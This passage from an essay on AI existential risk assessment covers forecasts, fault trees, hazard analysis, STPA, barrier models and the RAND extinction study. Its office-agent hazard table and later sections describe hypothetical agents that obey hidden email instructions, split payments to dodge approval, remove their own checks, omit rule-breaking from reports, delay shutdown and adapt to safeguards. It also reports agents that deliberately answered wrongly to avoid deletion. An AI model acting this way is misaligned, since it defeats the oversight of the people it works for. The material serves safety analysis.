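| Attenders at a 2026 summit on existential security | 59 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% |
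| Language models, 2026 | 241 | The same as for the AI researchers | 10% |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, because their outcomes and deadlines differ. Extinction alone ought to be less likely than extinction or disempowerment. The estimates also depend heavily on who answers. The summit brought together leading figures in AI safety and existential risk, who would probably have chosen other work if they thought the danger was tiny. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* found an even higher figure among people who came to a discussion of the subject at Harvard, whose median answer before it began was between 40 and 60 per cent. Carlsmith recognised the same problem in his own case, since most people he discussed the subject with were already worried about it.

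Forecasters within a group can disagree more than the groups differ from each other, and a median shows almost none of that disagreement. Excluding seven people who answered exactly zero, the middle 90 per cent of estimates of AI extinction risk by 2100 from the tournament's experts and superforecasters still ranged from well below 0.001 per cent to 37 per cent.

Participants in the tournament also estimated the probability that, by 2100, AI would kill more than 10 per cent of humanity within a five-year period. The medians were 12 per cent for the experts and 2.13 per cent for the superforecasters. Dividing the extinction medians by these gives a rough idea of how likely each group thought it was that such a catastrophe would end in near-extinction. The result is 25 per cent for the experts and 18 per cent for the superforecasters. These are ratios of medians, so they may not match what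 any individual believed. But they suggest that the groups, whose extinction estimates differ by a factor of eight, disagreed mostly about whether AI would cause a catastrophe and much less about whether people would survive one.

A newer panel might show where that disagreement comes from. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes questions in which people assume a particular pace of AI progress before estimating the harm. If experts and superforecasters gave similar estimates for the same pace, their dispute would be mainly about how fast AI will progress.

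The language models agreed with each other much more than people do. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports answers to the researchers' question from models by 33 developers, and the middle 90 per cent of those answers fell between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent. This agreement isn't equivalent to a consensus among 241 experts, because the models learned from much of the same writing, including earlier surveys and arguments about this question. It may show little more than what people tend to write about it.

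CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) reports one person's estimate. The researcher knows the technology well, but nobody has a record of predicting extinctions. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) covers a recent survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced AI. That is a view about policy, and a person could hold it while thinking the chance of disaster was only 1 per cent.

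### Why these numbers are hard to calibrate

A forecaster is well calibrated if the things they call 10 per cent likely happen about 10 per cent of the time. Insurers can check flood models against records of past floods, but there are no records of AI catastrophes, and the estimates are meant to help prevent any from happening. Jackson and colleagues discussed this difficulty with 22 experts at a workshop, mainly in relation to cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and some kinds of loss of control, but did not find a solution.

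Fault trees have succeeded in nuclear engineering, but they are harder to apply to AI. A reactor has known components, and engineers can list most of the ways they fail. An AI system that can attempt almost any task may fail in ways that nobody listed. Any set of scenarios is therefore likely to be incomplete, and the workshop concluded that many current methods may give only a lower bound on the total risk. Such a bound can show that a danger deserves attention, but because the true risk may be higher, it can't show that a system is safe enough to release.

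Most current models also assume that their parameters are independent, which Jackson and colleagues say is rarely justified. An AI that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at evading detection, so if one estimate is too low, the other probably is too. Estimating these connections is a lot of work, since five parameters form ten pairs and ten parameters form forty-five. A Bayesian network, a diagram showing how the probability of each event depends on others, can represent a shared cause like the race in the invented example. But an event with ten yes-or-no causes may need 1,024 separate probabilities, and ordinary Bayesian networks can't represent feedback, such as defenders changing their methods after an attack. With so little data, a more detailed model can look more precise while relying on more guesses.

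The inputs to these estimates are also weak. Benchmarks show that a system has an ability, but not how often anyone will use it or what harm would follow. Incident reports often don't record what the AI contributed. Few people understand both AI and a field such as biological weapons well enough to estimate how one affects the other. Some researchers use language models as simulated experts instead, but the models' estimates can be consistent and plausible without being accurate. Asking AI systems how dangerous AI systems are is also somewhat circular, particularly if future systems can tell how their answers will be used.

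The participants thought researchers could partly check these estimates. A trial can measure how much a model helps inexperienced hackers with a set task, and researchers can compare the result with the figure they assumed for that step. They can also vary each input to see how much it affects the final probability, and record the evidence behind every assumption so that they know what to revise when a more capable model appears. None of these checks tests the final probability itself, which is one reason some analysts prefer to look for hazards without assigning a probability.

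Jackson and colleagues recommend using several models with different assumptions and looking for conclusions they share. Two models might give very different total risks even though the same precaution reduces the risk most in both. The invented fault tree is an example. If the events are independent, removing the AI's control of machines cuts the risk from 0.42 to 0.23 per cent, and halving the chance that monitors miss its plan cuts it to 0.21 per cent. With the race included, the same precautions cut the risk from 1.8 per cent to 0.99 and 0.92 per cent respectively. Better monitoring reduces the risk slightly more in both cases, although the totals differ by a factor of more than four.

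## Looking for hazards without assigning a probability

A safety engineer examining a new machine usually asks how it could hurt somebody before asking how often that will happen. *Applying the “SOTEC” framework of sociotechnical risk analysis*, a paper about a robot swarm designed for a public cloakroom, uses international safety standards to distinguish hazard from risk. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as an unguarded blade. Risk also includes the probability and severity of the harm.

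Engineers look for hazards before estimating their probability because an estimate can't include a failure that nobody has thought of. People can also deal with many hazards without knowing how likely they are, as when a factory puts a guard over a blade without consulting accident statistics. This helps considerably with AI, where fault trees and expert forecasts produce very different estimates.

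Finding hazards is harder when the system doesn't exist yet. Nobody has drawings or a list of parts for a finished human-level AI, and how it could fail will depend on the tools and permissions its owners give it. An analyst can imagine one system in detail, though nobody may ever build it, or can discuss human-level AI in general and find only general dangers.

### The 2021 review of AGI risks

Most early researchers discussed AGI in general. In *The risks associated with Artificial General Intelligence*, McLean, Read and colleagues (2021) searched three databases in August 2020 for journal articles about the risks of AI at or above human level. They found 136 records, including 39 duplicates. Only 11 articles met their criteria, and those articles' reference lists supplied another five.

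Eight of the 16 articles were philosophical discussions. Five used some kind of model, including Barrett and Baum's fault tree, two assessed existing standards and laws, and one was a survey. McLean and colleagues sorted the risks into six classes:

- An AGI removes itself from the control of its owners or managers.
- People give an AGI unsafe goals, or it develops them itself.
- A race to build the first AGI produces an unsafe one.
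- An AGI has poor ethics, or can't reason about morality.
- Existing laws and risk management can't cope with AGI.
- An AGI threatens humanity as a whole.

The classes overlap because some describe causes and others results. If a race between companies produced an AI with unsafe goals, which then escaped control and threatened humanity, that sequence would belong to four of the six classes. The list fairly summarizes what people were worried about, but an engineer couldn't use it to check a design.

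McLean and colleagues criticised the methods of the 16 articles they reviewed. Only three articles said what the AGI would be used for or what kind of system it was. Most formal risk assessment methods need a description of a system's tasks and goals, and the newest also need a description of the organisation around it. They concluded that nobody could accurately forecast the range of risks without these details. They also found no studies of AGI in defence or health care, although a 2017 survey had counted nine AGI projects with military connections.

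The search found few articles partly because it left out books, preprints and conference papers. McLean and colleagues acknowledge that computer scientists normally publish new research at conferences. Their complaint about vague systems is less true in late 2026, because researchers can now study real agents with known tools and permissions.

### An imagined combat aircraft

Several members of the same team then did the kind of work they had found missing. In *When tomorrow comes*, Salmon, McLean and colleagues (2024) looked for risks in a future uncrewed combat aircraft system run by an AGI. They used two methods from human factors, the study of how people and technology work together.

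Work Domain Analysis represents a system as a diagram with several levels. The system's purposes are at the top, the values it has to respect and the functions it performs are in the middle, and its physical equipment is at the bottom. Lines connect each item to the items it supports. In the "Broken Nodes" version, the analyst supposes that one item has failed and follows the lines to see what else would go wrong.

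Event Analysis of Systemic Teamwork maps the tasks, the people and machines that do them, and the information that passes between them. In the "Broken Links" version, the analyst breaks one connection at a time and asks what would happen if the information didn't get through.

In a simplified example, one function of such an aircraft is identifying a target. This function depends on a camera and supports both the purpose of completing the mission and the value of protecting civilians. If the analyst breaks the camera node, the aircraft may mistake a bus for a military lorry. If the analyst instead breaks the node for protecting civilians, all the equipment still works, and the aircraft correctly recognises a bus full of people but attacks anyway because a missile launcher is parked behind it.

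Broken communication links can cause other problems, even when the aircraft's camera works and its goal is sound. If a commander learns that refugees have entered the area but the message doesn't reach the aircraft, it might attack based on old information. The aircraft might also fail to report that it is unsure about a target, so the commander approves an attack without knowing about the doubt.

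Salmon and colleagues found five main categories of risk: sub-optimal performance, goal alignment, super-intelligence, over-control and enfeeblement. They think existing design processes in defence can manage most of the risks from sub-optimal performance, but say that goal alignment and super-intelligence are new to conventional safety management. They propose controls on AGI developers, inside the AGI, and in the wider organisation and society.

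A companion paper, Salmon's *It's risk Jim but not as we know it*, reaches a similar conclusion using only the Broken Nodes method. It reports that the most critical risks arise when the AGI pursues its goals at the expense of other values or becomes too intelligent for people to manage, not when it performs poorly.

Real military aircraft are still much more limited. The OECD's *US Air Force Tests AI-Enabled Drone in Live Missile Launch* (2026) describes a test in which a YFQ-44A drone located and targeted a digital threat by itself, but a human decided to fire. Nobody was hurt, but the OECD's monitor recorded the test because of possible future harm. The scale is growing, however. The OECD's *US Air Force Awards Contracts for Semi-Autonomous Combat Aircraft Fleet* (2026) reports that the Air Force has ordered around 1,000 semi-autonomous aircraft to fly alongside crewed fighters.

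### Which risks remain without the aircraft

None of the five categories requires an aircraft, though some of the risks within them do. Software alone can't crash into a hillside or fire a missile, but it can still perform badly, for example by deleting the wrong records, or pursue a goal at the expense of other values. Super-intelligence doesn't require an aircraft either, but it doesn't apply to an AI that stays at human level.

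The names of the other two categories suggest that an AI could take too much control away from people, and that people could lose the ability to manage without it. Both problems could be worse in an office than in an air force, because far more people would work with the system. *Understanding Cognition-Induced Risks in Agentic AI Systems* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 670 people that linked daily use of language models to less independent thinking, though the link doesn't show which caused the other.

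An aircraft can be in only one place at a time and has to land when it runs out of fuel. Software that runs as many copies has neither limit and is harder to find, although a combat aircraft is more immediately lethal.

### A hazard table for an office agent

Suppose a company gives a human-level AI an office job, with an email account, a budget and permission to edit its own scripts. The table lists some of the hazards. The company and its safeguards are invented, but several of the failures resemble behaviour that researchers have seen in tests.

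| Function | Way it could fail | Effect | Existing barrier | How people would notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads email | Obeys an instruction that an outsider has hidden in a message | Sends customers' data to a stranger | Filter on incoming messages | Log of outgoing messages |
| Pays suppliers | Splits a large payment to stay under the approval limit | Spends money without a manager's agreement | A manager approves payments over $1,000 | Monthly check of the payment log |
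| Hires contractors | Divides a job so that nobody can see its purpose | A worker unknowingly helps with something dangerous | List of approved contractors | A contractor asks questions |
| Reports to managers | Leaves out a rule it has broken | Managers give it more freedom than they should | Managers can read the original documents | Spot checks against the log of its actions |
| Edits its own scripts | Removes a check that slows it down | Later mistakes get through | A programmer reviews changes | Log of changes |
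| Stops when told to | Finishes its task first | Harm continues after the order | IT staff can cancel its passwords | Practice shutdowns |

In four of the six rows, people rely on a log to detect the failure. If the agent could edit the logs, they might miss all four failures. The company can prevent this by keeping the logs on a machine the agent can't change, even if it doesn't know how likely the agent is to tamper with them.

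A table like this lists failures one at a time, so it can miss combinations. The agent might divide a dangerous job among several contractors, pay each less than $1,000 and leave the project out of its report. Each failure looks minor in its own row, but together they would let the agent cause physical harm without any manager knowing.

Wang and colleagues recommend safeguards for agents, including filters on requests, audits of responses and limits on what an agent can do while it is working. They also recommend a sandbox, an isolated environment that keeps an agent away from money, power supplies and network services. They would let only humans authorise actions that affect infrastructure such as power and transport. They admit that even with a sandbox it is hard to detect when an agent is using more access than it needs.

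### When every part works properly

Harm can occur even when every part of a system works, so listing the ways each part can fail can miss hazards. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) recommends System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for studying how the parts of a system control one another. For each control action, such as an order to stop, the analyst asks what would happen if it were never given, given when it shouldn't be, given too early or too late, or applied for the wrong length of time.

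Timing is a particular problem with AI because software can act much faster than people. Suppose the office agent makes 100 payments a minute, and an alarm sounds as soon as one looks suspicious. Ten minutes later, a manager reads the alert and orders the agent to stop, which it does at once. The alarm, the manager and the agent all worked as intended, but 1,000 payments have gone out. A limit of five payments a minute would have reduced this to 50. The analysis justifies the limit without an estimate of how often suspicious payments occur.

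### Six barriers

Sienicki and Sienicki's October 2026 paper applies similar reasoning to the largest disasters. It asks which barriers would have to fail before an AI could cause a permanent catastrophe. For an AI that acts against its designers' intentions, Sienicki and Sienicki give an illustrative sequence of six:

- **Technical alignment** fails if the system doesn't respect the goals or limits its designers intended.
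- **Evaluation** fails if tests miss a danger, or if people misunderstand or ignore the results.
- **Containment** fails if the system's actions or advice can do harm in the outside world. It doesn't have to escape, because its owners may have given it broad access for convenience.
- **Governance** fails if companies and regulators don't prevent an unsafe deployment.
- **Intervention** fails if nobody stops the harm in time.
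- **Preservation or recovery** fails if people can't survive, rebuild or regain control afterwards.

The barriers don't have to fail in this order, and some disasters would bypass one or more of them. For example, a terrorist might use an AI that follows instructions perfectly. A single barrier can prevent a catastrophe if it addresses the actual cause and acts in time.

Sienicki and Sienicki call their work a failure-mode analysis but say that it isn't a standard engineering Failure Modes and Effects Analysis (FMEA). In a typical FMEA, engineers score each failure on its severity, how often it occurs and how hard it is to detect. They multiply the three scores, and failures with higher products take priority. Sienicki and Sienicki give no such scores and don't estimate the probability of extinction.

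This is an honest choice, since nobody has good data for the scores, but a government can't use the analysis to decide which barrier to spend money on first. Any barrier's failure is also easy to imagine, so the list alone is not evidence of danger. It is more useful for organising evidence. In Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, for example, containment failed because of a configuration mistake and intervention came months late, but the damage was far too small to test recovery.

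Sienicki and Sienicki recommend stronger authorisation for actions that could have greater consequences, using checks that share as few weaknesses as possible. For example, an accountant who compares a payment with the original invoice adds more protection than a second copy of the model that approved the payment.

### RAND's study of extinction

In the RAND Corporation's 2025 report *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Michael Vermeer and his colleagues tested the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. Vermeer explains in Scientific American that they asked whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. They examined nuclear war, disease and climate change.

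They concluded that nuclear weapons probably couldn't cause extinction, even if an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads. People are too numerous and widely scattered for the explosions to kill everyone directly. The fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there aren't enough warheads to contaminate all the usable farmland.

The team did consider engineered pandemics a plausible extinction threat. The main obstacle would be reaching communities that had isolated themselves. Ordinary climate change wouldn't be enough, because people could move to places that remained habitable, such as the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, and a few hundred million tonnes of them could make the whole planet uninhabitable. An AI would have to arrange their production without international monitors stopping it.

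So the hypothesis failed for two of the three threats, although Vermeer thinks both scenarios would be immensely difficult to carry out and couldn't happen by accident. The analysis also led to practical recommendations without an estimate of probability. Reducing nuclear arsenals, restricting the most powerful greenhouse gases and improving disease surveillance would make people safer whether the threat came from an AI, a government or a terrorist group.

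The study covers only extinction, so it can't assess the danger of irreversible collapse or disempowerment. The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* also objects that an AI already in control wouldn't need advanced technology, because it could order one part of the population to kill another, which historical genocides show doesn't require modern weapons. This criticism is fair, since the study starts from three particular threats, but it assumes that the AI has already gained control, which is one of the hardest steps to explain.

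### Capability thresholds

AI developers use a similar approach when they set capability thresholds. A threshold describes an ability that would make a particular hazard serious, such as giving substantial help to someone making a biological weapon or, in one of Anthropic's thresholds, dramatically accelerating AI research. The developer tests its models for this ability and commits to stronger safeguards if it finds that a model has it. A developer can set a threshold without estimating the probability of a disaster, though it still has to decide how much ability is too much.

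*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) uses STPA to derive two requirements for this kind of arrangement. Safeguards must always be adequate for the model's actual capabilities and autonomy. If the model exceeds what they can handle, the system must detect this and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict what the model can do.

The word "always" makes the first requirement difficult to meet, because changing a model's scaffold or tools can make its last safety test out of date. A company that wanted to give the office agent access to a laboratory could have testers repeat the test with the new access before connecting it.

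A threshold for ability doesn't determine how much freedom a system should have. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a highly capable model can be allowed to recommend actions but not to carry them out. This restriction reduces the danger from unsupervised actions, but people may still follow bad advice, and a person who approves hundreds of recommendations a day may stop reading them carefully.

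Tests can also be falsely reassuring if a model deliberately does badly. In the *SurvAIval* experiments, agents sometimes gave wrong answers on purpose when a high score would lead to their deletion. A developer relying on such a test might conclude that the model was below a threshold it had already crossed.

### Systems that adapt to their safeguards

Hazard analysis works best when the ways a system can fail stay the same after engineers add a safeguard. A bearing wears out in much the same way whether or not anyone inspects it, but an AI agent may respond to a safeguard by trying a different approach, so blocking one type of failure can make another more common.

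Suppose the office agent makes 100 unauthorised payments a year, 90 by splitting invoices and 10 through a false supplier account. The company then blocks split invoices. If the agent doesn't adapt, unauthorised payments fall by 90 per cent, to 10. But if it tries the false account whenever a split invoice is blocked, and half of those attempts succeed, it makes 45 more payments that way and the total falls by only 45 per cent, to 55. In that case, a hazard table based on the agent's past behaviour would have predicted twice the actual reduction.

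An agent can adapt without planning to deceive people. It may keep looking for a way to finish its task, and training may reward whatever behaviour gets past the checks. McLean and colleagues also warned that early controls might stop working as an AGI redesigned itself. Sienicki and Sienicki's barriers and RAND's list of threats have the same problem, because a system could look for a weakness that the analysts hadn't considered.

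One article in the 2021 review proposed measuring an AI's intent to prevent a "treacherous turn", in which a system behaves well until it is strong enough to stop cooperating. Nobody can yet measure intent reliably, so a more practical approach is to borrow from computer security, where companies hire people to attack their defences and to attack them again after each repair. Analysts can attack a hazard table in the same way, assuming that the agent has read it, and repeat the attack after each revision.

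This approach favours safeguards that still work when the agent knows about them. If only large payments need approval, the agent can easily avoid the rule by splitting them into smaller ones. A bank can instead enforce a limit on the agent's total daily spending, but only across the accounts the bank knows about.
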